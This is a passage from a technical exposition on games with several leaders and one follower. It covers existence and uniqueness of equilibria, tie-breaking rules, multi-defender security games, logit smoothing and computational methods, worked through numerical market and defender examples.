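The follower has to see the number leader 2 actually draws. It adds ½ when leader 2 adds 0 and adds 0 when leader 2 adds 1, so it adds ¼ on average. Putting the leaders' average choices into the response function would give 0 instead. Pang and Fukushima mention (½, ½) as a possible "randomized" equilibrium of this game, but the second ½ is the average of leader 2's two possible draws, 0 and 1. If leader 2 actually chose ½, it would earn ¼, the lowest amount it can earn when leader 1 chooses ½.

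This equilibrium is a fairly weak prediction. Leader 1 loses nothing by choosing 0.6 every time, but leader 2 would then stop randomising and always add 1. Mixed equilibria make more sense when the game is played repeatedly and leaders have good reason to be unpredictable than when a company builds one plant.

Pang and Fukushima develop a different remedy more fully, in which the leaders have only partial information about the follower. In one version, each leader knows that y is between 0 and 1 and at least 1 − x₁ − x₂, and plans as if it could pick any such y. This game has exactly one equilibrium, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. There, leader 1 correctly expects the follower to choose y = 0, but leader 2 wrongly expects y = 1.

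Another version requires y to equal 1 − x₁ − x₂ and to be nonnegative. Its only equilibrium is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and both leaders now correctly expect the follower to add nothing. Pang and Fukushima consider this equilibrium more sensible, but it holds only because the model forbids leader 2 to take the total above 1. In the original game, leader 2 could earn ½ instead of 0 by adding 1. These models have solutions under fairly mild conditions, but a modeller should check whether the solution is also an equilibrium of the game with the follower's true response.

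### Potential functions

A *potential function* is a function P that changes by exactly as much as a leader's own cost whenever that leader alone changes its choice. If a list of the leaders' choices minimises P, no leader can lower its own cost by deviating, so the list is an equilibrium. A continuous function on a compact set always has a minimum, so an equilibrium exists if P is continuous and the set of possible lists is compact, even without convexity.

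If the reduced costs of two leaders with one number each are smooth, there is an easy test. The mixed second derivative of F₁ with respect to x₁ and x₂ must equal that of F₂. In the three-firm market, both are ½ as long as the leaders' total is below 12. A potential is

P = ½x₁² + ½x₂² + ½x₁x₂ − 6x₁ − 6x₂.

Its slope in each direction is the slope of that leader's reduced cost, and its minimum is at outputs of 4 and 4.

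This test needs a formula for the reduced costs, which many followers don't provide. Kulkarni and Shanbhag define a class of games that a modeller can recognise without solving the follower's problem. In a *quasi-potential* game, each leader's cost has the form

φᵢ(x) + h(x, y).

Suppose each leader i minimises a cost φᵢ(x) + h(x, y), where x lists the leaders' choices, y is the follower's choice, and h is the same for every leader. If the functions φᵢ have a potential π, then any pair (x, y) that minimises π(x) + h(x, y), with y restricted to the follower's best responses to x, is an equilibrium.

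When leader i alone deviates, π changes by as much as φᵢ, and h is the same function for every leader, so π + h changes by exactly as much as leader i's cost. Kulkarni and Shanbhag don't assume that the follower's response is unique or that the leaders' problems are convex. They also show that at a local minimum of π + h, no leader gains by a small deviation, although a large one might still lower that leader's cost.

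Their network users fit this form, because every user bears the full congestion cost h(y) and the rest of a user's cost depends only on its own traffic. Minimising the congestion cost minus the users' total benefit therefore gives an equilibrium. The users as a group could do better, because ten users together bear the congestion cost ten times, but it appears only once in the minimised function.

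The stockpile game isn't a quasi-potential game, because h would have to be both y (for leader 1) and −y (for leader 2). It has a weaker kind of potential if each leader has its own copy of the follower's choice. The function ½x₁ + y₁ − ½x₂ − y₂ changes by the same amount as the deviating leader's objective if leader 1 controls only x₁ and y₁ and leader 2 controls only x₂ and y₂. But there is only one follower, so when one leader deviates, both copies change.

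When both copies of y equal the follower's true response, they cancel and the supposed potential reduces to ½x₁ − ½x₂, which is lowest at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. If leader 2 switches from 1 to 0 at that point, its cost falls by ½ but the supposed potential rises by ½. We therefore can't draw conclusions about the game from a potential that treats y as a separate variable for each leader.

Kulkarni and Shanbhag restore an equilibrium by giving both leaders the same preference about the follower's contribution, y. Suppose both want it to be low, so that leader 2's cost becomes −½x₂ + y. The function to minimise is then ½x₁ − ½x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), which is lowest at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Leader 2 now wants to add as much as it can, which leaves no shortfall for leader 1 to fill, so neither gains by deviating.

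Now suppose that both leaders benefit from the follower's contribution, so leader 1's cost is ½x₁ − y and leader 2's is −½x₂ − y. The minimum is at x₁ = x₂ = 0, where the follower adds the whole unit. Leader 2's cost is the same as in the original game, including its hump, but an equilibrium exists because leader 1 never wants to add anything. Nonconvex costs are therefore a reason to look more closely, but a game in which one or more leaders have them may still have an equilibrium.

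A game can also have a potential without being quasi-potential. In the three-firm market, y enters leader 1's cost as x₁y and leader 2's as x₂y. These terms differ, so the market is not quasi-potential, even though it has the potential P.

### When there is only one equilibrium

If a game has several equilibria, a computer that finds one has not necessarily found the one that the leaders will play. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, gives conditions under which there is just one. For each leader, take the slope of its reduced cost with respect to its own choice, and put these slopes together in a list T(x). If each leader's reduced cost is convex in its own choice, a simple form of the condition is

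(T(x) − T(x′))·(x − x′) > 0

for every two different lists x and x′. Mathematicians call such a T *strictly monotone*. For a single player it means that the slope always increases, which makes the cost strictly convex. The general condition allows each leader's slope to have its own positive weight.

The proof resembles the one for the follower's Lipschitz constant. Suppose x and x′ are both equilibria. No leader can lower its cost by moving from its choice in x towards its choice in x′, so T(x)·(x′ − x) ≥ 0. Likewise, T(x′)·(x − x′) ≥ 0. Adding the two gives (T(x) − T(x′))·(x − x′) ≤ 0, which contradicts the condition unless x and x′ are the same.

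If T is smooth, it is enough to compute the matrix of its derivatives, add its transpose, and check that all eigenvalues of the sum are positive. In the three-firm market, T₁ = x₁ + ½x₂ − 6 and T₂ = ½x₁ + x₂ − 6. The matrix of derivatives has 1s on the diagonal and ½s off it, so its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, and adding the transpose doubles them to 3 and 1. A leader's best output is never above 6, so every equilibrium lies in the region where these formulas hold, and outputs of 4 and 4 are the only equilibrium.

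Hu and Fukushima prove a uniqueness result for two leaders that shows what the follower contributes. Leader 1's cost is

½x₁ᵀH₁x₁ + x₁ᵀE₁x₂ + x₁ᵀD₁y,

and leader 2's has the same form. The terms x₁ᵀD₁y and x₂ᵀD₂y also appear in the follower's cost, but with a minus sign, as if each leader paid that amount to the follower. The rest of the follower's cost is a strictly convex quadratic function of y, and its only constraints are linear equations.

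In this setting, an equilibrium exists if H₁ and H₂ have no negative eigenvalues and the choice sets are nonempty, compact and convex. It is unique if the matrix J with rows (H₁, E₁) and (E₂, H₂) is positive definite, meaning zᵀJz > 0 for every nonzero z. This condition involves only how the leaders directly affect themselves and each other, because the follower's reaction adds a matrix with no negative eigenvalues.

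For example, let each leader choose one number, with H₁ = H₂ = 1 and D₁ = D₂ = 1, and let the rest of the follower's cost be ½y². The follower chooses y = x₁ + x₂, and its reaction adds a matrix with 2s on the diagonal and 1s off it. The theorem requires E₁ + E₂ to be between −2 and 2. If E₁ = E₂ = 1.5, this condition fails. The equilibrium is still unique, because the full matrix has 3s on the diagonal and 2.5s off it. The follower's reaction can therefore make an equilibrium unique when the leaders' direct effects on each other would not.

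The same matrix condition also guarantees a unique equilibrium when each leader knows only the ranges of certain numbers in its own cost and in the follower's problem and prepares for the worst case, as long as those ranges are compact sets. The two leaders may even expect different responses from the follower.

The theorem doesn't cover the three-firm market, where x₁y has the same sign in leader 1's cost and the follower's. There the follower's reaction subtracts from the matrix, lowering the diagonal entries from 2 to 1 and the others from 1 to ½. Hu and Fukushima also exclude followers with inequality constraints, such as y ≥ 0, because these can make the leaders' problems nonconvex. Herty and colleagues allow such constraints in a family of games where the leaders' problems stay convex, but even there, a constraint that starts to bind can turn one equilibrium into infinitely many.

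### Infinitely many ways to keep the follower out

Suppose firm 3 in the three-firm market pays 3 per unit to produce, while firms 1 and 2 still pay nothing. If the leaders' total output is Q, the follower's best output is (9 − Q)/2 when Q is below 9 and zero otherwise. The price is then (15 − Q)/2 if the follower produces and 12 − Q if it doesn't. Both formulas give a price of 3 at Q = 9.

Suppose the leaders' total output is exactly 9. If leader 1 produces slightly less, the follower enters and makes up half the difference. If leader 1 produces slightly more, the follower is already producing nothing and can't cut back, so the price falls by the full amount of the increase. The slope of leader 1's profit is therefore (6 − x₁)/2 just below the total of 9 and 3 − x₁ just above it. Leader 1 has no incentive to change its output if the slope below isn't negative and the slope above isn't positive,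 which requires x₁ to be between 3 and 6. The same is true of leader 2.

Each leader's profit is concave in its own output, so a leader that can't gain from a small change can't gain from a large one. Any two leader outputs that add up to 9, with each between 3 and 6, are therefore an equilibrium in which the follower stays out. For example, the leaders could produce 3 and 6, or 4.5 each.

In every equilibrium, the two leaders produce exactly 9 in total and the follower produces nothing. If the follower produced something, the leaders' first-order conditions would give a total of 10, but the follower would produce nothing at that total. If the leaders produced more than 9, they would be competing as an ordinary duopoly and would want to produce only 8.

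The price is 3 in every equilibrium, so each leader prefers a split in which it produces more. It earns 9 by producing 3 units and 18 by producing 6. The definition of equilibrium does not determine which split occurs.

Rosen's condition has to hold across the kink as well as on either side of it, and checking each side separately would miss all this. Below a total of 9, the matrix of derivatives has 1s on the diagonal and ½s off it. Above 9, it has 2s on the diagonal and 1s off it. Both matrices pass the test, but T jumps at 9, and the inequality fails between some points on opposite sides of the jump, such as (6, 2.99) and (5.9, 3.11).

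Rounding off the kink in the follower's response leaves only one equilibrium, although the original game has several. If the follower's response is a smooth function of the leaders' total output, both leaders face the same price and expect the same reaction to an extra unit. Their first-order conditions can then hold only if they produce equal amounts, so the smoothed market has a single equilibrium, in which each leader produces about 4.5 units.

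Herty and colleagues prove that, with linear b and l, the smoothed versions of their games have exactly one equilibrium. The original games can have more than one. For example, let two leaders have costs ½x₁² + y and ½x₂² + y, with choices from 0 to 1 and the stockpile follower's response. Each leader's best response is to choose 1 minus the other's choice, so every pair of choices that sums to 1 is an equilibrium. The potential ½x₁² + ½x₂² + max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) has its only minimum at (½, ½), and smoothing leads to the same point, so both methods find this equilibrium but miss the others.

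In the market, whether there are many equilibria depends on the follower's unit cost, c:

| Follower's unit cost | Leaders' equilibrium outputs | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.4 | (12 + c)/3 each | Produces |
| From 2.4 to 4 | Any split of 12 − c with each leader between c and 2c | Stays out |
| Above 4 | 4 each | Stays out |

When the follower's unit cost c is above 4, the leaders can ignore the follower, because their ordinary duopoly price is too low for it to make a profit. When c is below 2.4, they let it produce, because keeping it out would take more output than they want to produce. Between these values, the leaders together produce just enough to keep the follower out, and they can split that output in infinitely many ways in equilibrium. The range of possible splits is widest when c is 3 and shrinks to a single split at 2.4 and at 4. An analyst who estimates c at 2.3 would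 predict a unique equilibrium, but if the true value is slightly higher, there may be infinitely many.

Gilbert and Vives (1986), in *Entry Deterrence and the Free Rider Problem*, find that established firms acting independently don't underinvest in keeping a newcomer out, even though each benefits from deterrence and would like the others to bear the cost. The firms may all earn less by preventing entry than they would under another arrangement.

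The market with c = 3 behaves the same way. The leaders must produce 9 units in total to keep the follower out, and each earns 3 per unit, so each would like to produce a larger share of the 9. But both would do better if they let the follower in. If each cut its output by a sixth, the leaders would produce 7.5 in total, the follower would produce 0.75, and the price would rise from 3 to 3.75. Each leader's profit would rise by about 4%, however they had split the 9 units. Neither will make the cut alone, because the follower would replace part of the lost output and the price would rise too little to make up for the leader's lost sales. For example, if each leader produced 4.5 and one cut its output by a sixth, its profit would fall from 13.5 to about 12.7.

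Das Varma and De Stefano (2022), by contrast, argue that established firms have an incentive to free-ride on one another's investments in barriers to entry, so a merger can increase total spending on deterrence and make entry less likely. In this market, a merger of the two leaders would make entry more likely, because the merged firm would produce 7.5 and let the follower in. The results differ because a firm that pays for a barrier also protects its rivals, while a firm that deters entry by producing more gets to sell the extra output. A modeller therefore needs to know how the established firms deter entry before predicting the effect of a merger.

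## Handling a follower who is indifferent between responses

Suppose town 1 lies at point 0 on a road and town 2 lies at point 1. A delivery company will open a depot at some point y between them, and every site costs it the same. Both towns want the depot nearby, so town 1 loses y and town 2 loses 1 − y. Before the company chooses, each town can pay 0.3 for its own depot, after which the company's choice no longer affects it.

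If each town assumes the company will pick that town's favourite site, town 1 expects y = 0 and town 2 expects y = 1. Neither builds, because each expects to lose nothing. But the two losses always add up to 1, so at least one town loses ½ or more and would have done better to pay 0.3 to build.

This contradiction can't arise with a single leader, because there is only one expectation to satisfy. A single leader can also often get the response it wants. If a supplier is indifferent between two contracts, a buyer can add a cent to the one it prefers. Two buyers who want different contracts can't both break the tie in their own favor.

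### Three ways to model the follower's choice

Let S(x) be the set of the follower's best responses to the leaders' choices x. If S(x) has more than one member, a leader's cost depends on which member it expects:

- In the *optimistic* formulation, leader i expects the response in S(x) that makes its own cost fᵢ smallest.
- In the *pessimistic* formulation, it expects the response that makes fᵢ largest.
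- In the *common-response* formulation, all leaders expect the same response y(x), chosen by a tie-breaking rule that picks one member of S(x) for every x.

The first two formulations give each leader its own copy of the follower's choice, and the copies need not agree. The third has a single copy, so its equilibria are subgame perfect, as they are when the follower's response is unique.

In the depot example, pessimistic towns each expect to lose 1, so both build. With a common response, only town 2 builds if the company's rule is to always pick site 0, and both build if it always picks ½. No rule leads to an equilibrium where neither builds, so the outcome in the optimistic equilibrium can't happen.

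For games with one leader, Caruso, Ceparano and Quartieri (2026), in *A characterization of subgame perfect equilibria in single-leader multi-follower games*, prove that, under standard continuity conditions, an outcome is subgame perfect exactly when the followers respond optimally and the leader's payoff lies between its pessimistic and optimistic values. In one of their examples, the leader picks x between −1 and 1 and earns −x − y, and a single follower is indifferent between y = x² and y = −x². A pessimistic leader picks x = −½ and earns ¼, while an optimistic one picks x = −1 and earns 2. Every payoff in between is also possible, because a leader that expects the worse response to every other choice has no reason to change from one that earns at least ¼.

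With several leaders, as Caruso and colleagues point out, optimistic and pessimistic equilibria generally have no such connection to subgame perfection.

### When an equilibrium exists

The three formulations coincide when the follower has a unique response, as in the stockpile game. That game therefore has no pure equilibrium under any of them, so no general existence theorem is possible without further conditions.

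Kulkarni and Shanbhag prove the main positive result for the optimistic formulation, which applies to quasi-potential games. In these games, the part of the cost that depends on the follower's response y is the same for every leader, so all leaders rank the responses in the same order and their optimistic expectations agree. Caruso and colleagues extend the idea to leaders with payoffs wᵢp(x, y) + hᵢ(x₋ᵢ), where the weights wᵢ are positive. Some leaders may care more than others about the response, but they still agree on which one is best. If p is continuous and the choice sets and the followers' problems are well behaved, a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. Neither result covers the two towns, because they disagree about every site.

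The pessimistic formulation is harder because even a single leader may have no best choice. For example, a principal has no best offer to an agent that refuses work when it is indifferent. Kulkarni and Shanbhag knew of no results guaranteeing an equilibrium with several pessimistic leaders. They show that in a quasi-potential game, any solution of a related worst-case optimisation problem is an equilibrium, but that problem may have no solution.

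With a common follower response, the existence of an equilibrium depends on the tie-breaking rule. A leader's cost can jump where the follower switches from one response to another, and the rule determines the cost at that point.

### Several defenders and one attacker

Security games illustrate these problems well because ties are common in them. Defenders first decide how often to protect each target, and an attacker then studies their patrols and strikes one target. Versions with a single defender have helped schedule canine patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and air marshals on US flights. But several agencies often share the job, as when neighbouring countries patrol the same waters.

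In the simplest model in *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015), each of n defenders guards one target worth v, which the defender loses if an attack succeeds. Protecting a target with probability q costs its defender cq on average. The attacker strikes the target with the lowest q.

Suppose there are two defenders and protection is cheap. If both are optimistic, neither protects its target, because each expects the attacker to break the tie by striking the other's target. *Multi-Defender security games on networks* (2014) likewise finds that the optimistic concept can lead to serious underinvestment in security, because it presupposes a single defender.

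Lou and colleagues instead use a common response in which the attacker picks at random among the tied targets. If all n defenders protect their targets with the same probability q below 1, a defender that raises its own q slightly cuts its risk of attack from 1/n to zero. The defenders therefore keep raising q until they all protect with certainty, which is an equilibrium exactly when v is at least c. This equilibrium can be very wasteful. With ten defenders, v = 5 and c = 1, the defenders spend 10 in total to prevent one attack that would have caused a loss of 5.

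If c is larger than v, there is no equilibrium in which each defender chooses a single protection probability. Each wants to protect its target slightly more than the others do, until all protect with certainty, at which point each would rather drop its protection and lose v. The best available substitute is an *ε-equilibrium*, in which no defender can gain more than ε by deviating. For two defenders with v = 1 and c = 2, the smallest possible ε is ¼, which occurs when both protect their targets with probability ½.

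### Near-equilibria when defenders share targets

In *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* (Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge, 2018), every defender can protect any target and has a fixed number of patrols to divide among them. The defenders patrol independently, so if two of them each cover a target half the time, at least one of them is there with probability ¾. All of them want every attack to fail, but they disagree about which target they would least mind seeing attacked.

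The attacker is normally indifferent between two or more targets. If it had a single favourite, the defenders could move some protection to that target from elsewhere and it would still be the favourite.

The standard argument for the optimistic assumption, that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor, is that a lone defender can break the tie itself by slightly reducing protection on the target it would rather see attacked. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) notes that researchers had long relied on this claim without studying it systematically, even for defenders with scheduling constraints. A defender whose patrols follow fixed routes may be unable to change the protection of one target without affecting others. For several defenders, Gan and colleagues choose the pessimistic formulation, which guarantees each defender a minimum payoff however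 the attacker breaks ties.

For example, suppose an attacker values four targets, A, B, C and D, equally, and two defenders have one patrol each. Defender 1 most fears an attack on A, then B, then C, then D. Defender 2 has the opposite ranking. Neither ranking depends on how well protected the targets are. Defender 1 splits its patrol equally between A and B, and defender 2 does the same with C and D, so each target is protected half the time.

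Defender 2, being pessimistic, now expects an attack on D. It can draw the attack to C by protecting C slightly less. Halving any such reduction would still draw the attack to C and would leave C better protected, but with no reduction defender 2 again expects an attack on D. It therefore has no best choice, and the game has no exact equilibrium.

The situation with a tiny reduction at C is still very nearly stable. Defender 1 would prefer an attack on D, but it has no patrols there to withdraw. It can redirect the attacker only to A or B, which it likes less than C. Defender 2 could redirect the attacker to D, but it likes D less than C. As the reduction shrinks to zero, so does the most that either defender can gain by deviating.

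Gan and colleagues prove that if the attacker wants attacks to succeed and every defender wants them to fail, an ε-equilibrium exists for every ε above zero, and these near-equilibria have a limit as ε goes to zero. Deciding whether a game has an exact equilibrium is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for all large games. But an algorithm can approximate a limit to any desired precision in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

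The algorithm searches for a common level to which the defenders can protect the targets. It starts with a trial level, and the defenders take turns, each protecting its most important targets up to that level until its patrols run out. If some targets are still short, the algorithm lowers the level, and if patrols are left over, it raises it. The last target to receive protection should be left slightly exposed. In the example, defender 1 protects A and B, and defender 2 protects D and then C, so the attack falls on C. If the defenders' rankings of the targets depend on how much protection the targets have, the algorithm must also find a level that produces the same rankings it used.

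If defender 2 goes first, the last target is B, and the attack falls there instead. The patrols are the same in both limits, but defender 1 prefers an attack on C and defender 2 prefers one on B. *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games* (Gan, Elkind and colleagues, 2020) makes the choice of target explicit by defining an equilibrium as a list of strategies together with a named target. All defenders expect an attack on the named target if nobody deviates, and a defender considering a deviation expects an attack on the worst of the targets that would then be tied.

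The same paper examines whether defenders could do better by pooling their patrols. Two defenders who each cover a target half the time could raise its protection from ¾ to 1 by taking turns. But no method of coordinating can guarantee every defender at least as much as it gets in its favourite uncoordinated equilibrium. In the four-target game, for example, defender 1 would accept only an attack on C or D, and defender 2 only an attack on A or B. With three or more targets, no method that guarantees each defender even its least favourite equilibrium payoff can also ensure that defenders never gain by lying about their preferences. The later journal version, *Defense coordination in security games*, gives methods for every combination of the paper's goals that these results don't rule out.

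Defenders could also form smaller alliances. In *Coalition Formation in Multi-Defender Security Games*, Mutzari et al. give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one arrangement that no group of defenders would want to leave, though finding all such arrangements is NP-hard.

Tie-breaking rules other than pessimism can also work. In *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (2023), the attacker breaks ties either against or in favour of whichever defender deviates. This choice strongly affects which equilibria exist. A game may also have no equilibrium because of limits on how defenders can schedule their patrols.

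### Leaders who commit to a joint plan

In *Computing Correlated Strategies to Commit to with Multiple Leaders*, Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti instead have the leaders commit to a joint lottery over everyone's actions. A mediator draws a combination of actions and privately tells each player its part. The leaders must obey, and the followers obey because no other action would give them a higher payoff. If a follower is indifferent, it follows the mediator's recommendation, so all the leaders have the same expectation of what it will do.

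Before play begins, any leader can opt out and become a follower. In one example, leader 1 gets 5 and leader 2 gets 0. Leader 2 stays in because, if it left, the plan would have leader 1 take an action that gives both of them 0. Leader 1 would rather opt out too than carry out this threat. Requiring the plan to make staying in worthwhile for the remaining leaders at every step rules out the threat, and the leaders could then get 4 and 1.

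An equilibrium always exists with or without this extra requirement, but may not exist if the plan must also be efficient for the remaining leaders after every possible exit. In suitable classes of games, finding an equilibrium with or without the extra requirement takes polynomial time, but finding the best one that satisfies it is intractable.

Gan and colleagues object that a defender in a security game often can't become a follower. They also dislike a solution that gets players to cooperate by threatening them with something worse than no agreement.

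### Smoothing the response

Two sellers with no costs set prices, and a buyer who cares only about price then buys one unit from one of them. The buyer is indifferent when the prices are equal. If each seller expects to win a tie, any common price can be an equilibrium. At a price of 10, for example, each expects to earn 10, so neither wants to charge less. Under any common-response rule, however, at least one seller sometimes loses the sale at a tie. If the price is positive, that seller gains by charging slightly less, so the only equilibrium price is zero.

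A common repair is to make the buyer's response smooth. A *logit* buyer chooses seller 1 with probability

s₁ = 1/(1 + e^((p₁ − p₂)/t)).

The *temperature* t is a positive number that measures how loosely the buyer's choice follows price. The buyer is equally likely to choose either seller when their prices are equal, and it almost always chooses the cheaper one when t is tiny.

The logit response passes the L/μ test. If y is the probability of buying from seller 1, the logit formula gives the value of y that minimises

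p₁y + p₂(1 − y) + t[y ln y + (1 − y) ln(1 − y)].

The last term is lowest at y = ½, so it moves the buyer towards an even split of its purchases. Its second derivative is t/(y(1 − y)), which is at least 4t, so μ = 4t. The prices enter the slope as p₁ − p₂, so L = √2. The response therefore has a Lipschitz constant of L/μ = √2/(4t), or about 0.35/t, which is finite for every t > 0 but grows without limit as t approaches 0.

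Seller 1 earns p₁s₁. The slope of s₁ with respect to p₁ is −s₁(1 − s₁)/t, so the first-order condition is

s₁ − p₁s₁(1 − s₁)/t = 0,

which simplifies to p₁(1 − s₁) = t. For seller 2, the same steps give p₂s₁ = t. If seller 1 charged more than seller 2, s₁ would be smaller than 1 − s₁, and p₁(1 − s₁) would be larger than p₂s₁. But both must equal t, so the prices must be the same. Then s₁ = ½, and each seller charges 2t and earns t.

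These prices are an equilibrium as well as a stationary point. As seller 1 raises its price from zero, p₁(1 − s₁) rises steadily, so its profit increases until p₁(1 − s₁) reaches t and then decreases.

| Temperature | Equilibrium price | Slope of s₁ at equal prices | Chance of a sale when charging 0.1 more than the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.25 | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −2.5 | 26.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | −25 | Less than 0.01% |

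As t approaches zero, the slope grows without limit and the price tends to zero, which is the equilibrium price for the buyer who cares only about price.

Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, smooth the attacker's behavior in a similar way without requiring the logit formula. They mainly assume that the attack probabilities change smoothly and that any target worth at least δ less to the attacker than the best one has less than an ε chance of attack. A logit attacker with a low enough temperature satisfies these assumptions. Except in games with so much protection that an attack would almost surely fail, they can compute in polynomial time a strategy for each defender such that no defender can gain more than Bδ + Cε by changing its own strategy, where B and C depend on the game. A small error in the assumed payoffs or attack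 probabilities then raises the possible gain only slightly, whereas with exact ties the same error could send the attack to a different target.

### When smoothing is a fair model

Smoothing changes the follower's behaviour, which can affect the outcome. Here, the sellers' entire profit comes from the buyer's willingness to pay more than it has to. If a modeller picks t = 0.1 only to help a computer solve the problem, the predicted price of 0.2 only reflects that choice.

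As in the stockpile game, smoothing doesn't guarantee a pure equilibrium. Take the two defenders with v = 1 and c = 2, and let the attacker choose by the logit formula, comparing the expected gains 1 − q₁ and 1 − q₂. At t = 0.05, the first-order conditions hold when both defenders protect with probability 0.7, which costs each 1.55 on average. A defender that dropped its protection would almost certainly be attacked but would lose only about 1, so this is not an equilibrium. At t = 0.25, there is an equilibrium in which neither defender protects, because a little extra protection no longer diverts enough attacks to be worth its cost.

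Mutzari and colleagues give several reasons why a smooth response can be realistic. Defenders must infer the attacker's goals from incomplete data. The attacker may have limited computing power and must estimate the defenders' patrols from noisy observations. A buyer may likewise misread a price or have small preferences that the sellers can't see.

A modeller with data on choices can test the logit formula, which implies that

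ln(s₁/s₂) = −(p₁ − p₂)/t,

where s₂ = 1 − s₁. If 27% of buyers choose a seller that charges 1 more than its rival, t is about 1. About 12% should then choose a seller that charges 2 more. If the real figure is closer to 25%, buyers probably have some loyalty that the formula leaves out, and 2t is a poor guide to the price.

The formula can also fail when the number of options changes, because it assumes that the odds between two options don't depend on the other options. If seller 1 listed the same product twice at its rival's price, a logit buyer would buy from it two-thirds of the time. A real buyer who noticed that the listings were identical would probably still choose each seller about half the time.

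If the follower always chooses a best response and smoothing is only a convenience, the modeller should solve the game at several decreasing temperatures t to estimate the limit of the solutions, then check whether that limit is an equilibrium of the original game under a stated tie-breaking rule. The sellers' price of zero passes this check. The defenders' first-order solution fails it because, as t falls, the solution approaches protection with probability 1, from which each defender would prefer to deviate.

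## Computing an equilibrium and checking the answer

A solution to the leaders' first-order conditions may not be an equilibrium, as the example of the two defenders shows. Most computer methods solve such conditions, so after computing a candidate, a modeller needs to check that no leader can gain by deviating from it. The methods below run from the simplest to the most elaborate, which is also a sensible order for trying them.

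### Repeated best response

The simplest method needs no new theory:

1. Pick a starting choice for every leader.
2. Find each leader's best choice against its rivals' current choices, recomputing the follower's response for every option.
3. Repeat until the choices stop changing.

The leaders can update their choices simultaneously (the Gauss–Jacobi method) or take turns, each responding to the others' latest choices (the Gauss–Seidel method).

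In the three-firm market, suppose the two leaders start at zero and update together. Each produces 6, then 3, then 4.5, then 3.75, approaching the equilibrium output of 4. A leader cuts its output by half a unit for every unit its rival adds, so each round halves the distance to the equilibrium.

With a third leader, the equilibrium output is 3 each, but the leaders never reach it if they start from zero and all update at once. In the first round, each leader faces no competing output and produces 6. In the next, each faces rivals who make 12 between them, so it produces nothing, and the cycle repeats. Each leader still offsets half of any change in its rivals' total, but it now has two rivals, so its error changes sign every round without shrinking.

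Having the leaders take turns fixes this. The first leader produces 6, the second responds with 3 and the third with 1.5. In the next round they produce 3.75, 3.38 and 2.44, then 3.09, 3.23 and 2.84. As long as the leaders' total stays at or below 12, the market has a potential function, and every turn lowers it. The leaders can also keep updating together if each moves only halfway to its best response. Starting from zero, three leaders then each reach 3 in one round. Near the equilibrium, halfway moves converge for up to six leaders, and larger groups need smaller steps.

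If every update is a true best response and the reduced costs are continuous, any point the choices converge to is an equilibrium. A cycle shows that the method has failed, but it doesn't prove that no equilibrium exists. In the three-leader market, the choices cycle even though there is an equilibrium.

Pang and Fukushima's stockpile game has no equilibrium, so the leaders' best responses cycle. Starting from (0, 0), their choices go around the four corners forever, whether they take turns or update together. They also keep cycling if each leader moves only halfway to its best response. Shrinking the moves over time stops the cycling, but this is worse because the result can be mistaken for an equilibrium. If the leaders move 1/t of the way to their best responses in round t, their choices spiral into (½, ½) and appear to converge, but leader 2 could earn ¼ more there by switching to 0 or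 1.

### Solving all the leaders' conditions at once

Repeated best response solves many small problems. The alternative is one large system, in which the follower's optimality conditions replace the follower. In the market, let s = 2y − 12 + x₁ + x₂, which is the slope of the follower's cost. The follower's output is optimal if

y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0 and ys = 0.

The last equation is a *complementarity condition*. Either the follower produces and the slope is zero, or it produces nothing and the slope may be positive. Each leader now chooses both its own output and y, subject to these conditions. Together, the leaders' problems form an *equilibrium problem with equilibrium constraints*, or EPEC.

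Each leader's first-order conditions include a multiplier λᵢ, which puts a price on a small shift in the follower's condition. If the follower produces, leader 1's conditions are

x₁ − 2λ₁ = 0 and 12 − 2x₁ − x₂ − y + λ₁ = 0.

Leader 2 has two similar equations, and the follower's equation is s = 0. This gives five equations in five unknowns, with the solution x₁ = x₂ = 4, y = 2 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 2. The multiplier λ₁ equals x₁/2, which is the anticipation term from the reduced game. Solving the system gives this term without requiring the response function, which is the main advantage of this approach when the response has no formula.

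In *Solving Multi-Leader-Common-Follower Games*, Leyffer and Munson (2005) develop this approach for general games. It requires the follower's problem to be convex, with well-behaved constraints. Without convexity, a maximum or saddle point of the follower's cost can also satisfy the conditions.

A kink, where y and s are both zero, needs special care. There, each leader has one multiplier for y ≥ 0 and another for s ≥ 0, and both must be nonnegative. A point that passes this test for every leader is *strongly stationary*. Under a regularity condition on the constraints, every equilibrium is strongly stationary. But a strongly stationary point need not be an equilibrium, because complementarity conditions make each leader's problem nonconvex.

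In the stockpile game, leader 1's two multipliers are both ½ wherever x₁ + x₂ = 1. Leader 2's are both −½ if x₂ is strictly between 0 and 1, and at least one is negative if x₂ is 0 or 1, so every point on this line fails the sign test. No other point passes either, so the full system has no solution, which is correct. A program that skipped the sign test would accept every point on the line.

The combined system is awkward to solve because the multipliers aren't unique and the conditions don't match the unknowns one to one. Leyffer and Munson try several approaches. One is to look for the smallest multipliers that satisfy the conditions. Another is to minimise the sum of all the products that should be zero, such as ys, subject to the remaining conditions. If the minimum is zero, the point is strongly stationary. If the solver stops at a positive value, it has failed to find such a point.

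They also propose a smaller, *price-consistent* system, in which all leaders share the same multipliers. Any solution of it also solves the full system, so they suggest trying it first. But requiring shared multipliers can rule out real equilibria. In the symmetric market both multipliers are 2, so the equilibrium also solves the smaller system. When firm 1 pays 2 per unit to produce, the leaders produce 1.33 and 5.33, and the equilibrium does not solve the smaller system because the multipliers differ, at 0.67 and 2.67.

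The smaller system works best when y enters every leader's cost through the same term. If the rest of each leader's cost also depends only on that leader's own choice, the system is equivalent to the first-order conditions of a single minimisation problem. This is a special case of Kulkarni and Shanbhag's quasi-potential games, in which a modeller can minimise one function instead of using the other methods.

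### What the tests found

Leyffer and Munson ran these methods on 30 randomly generated games and a handful of others, including electricity markets. The average numbers of iterations for the random games were:

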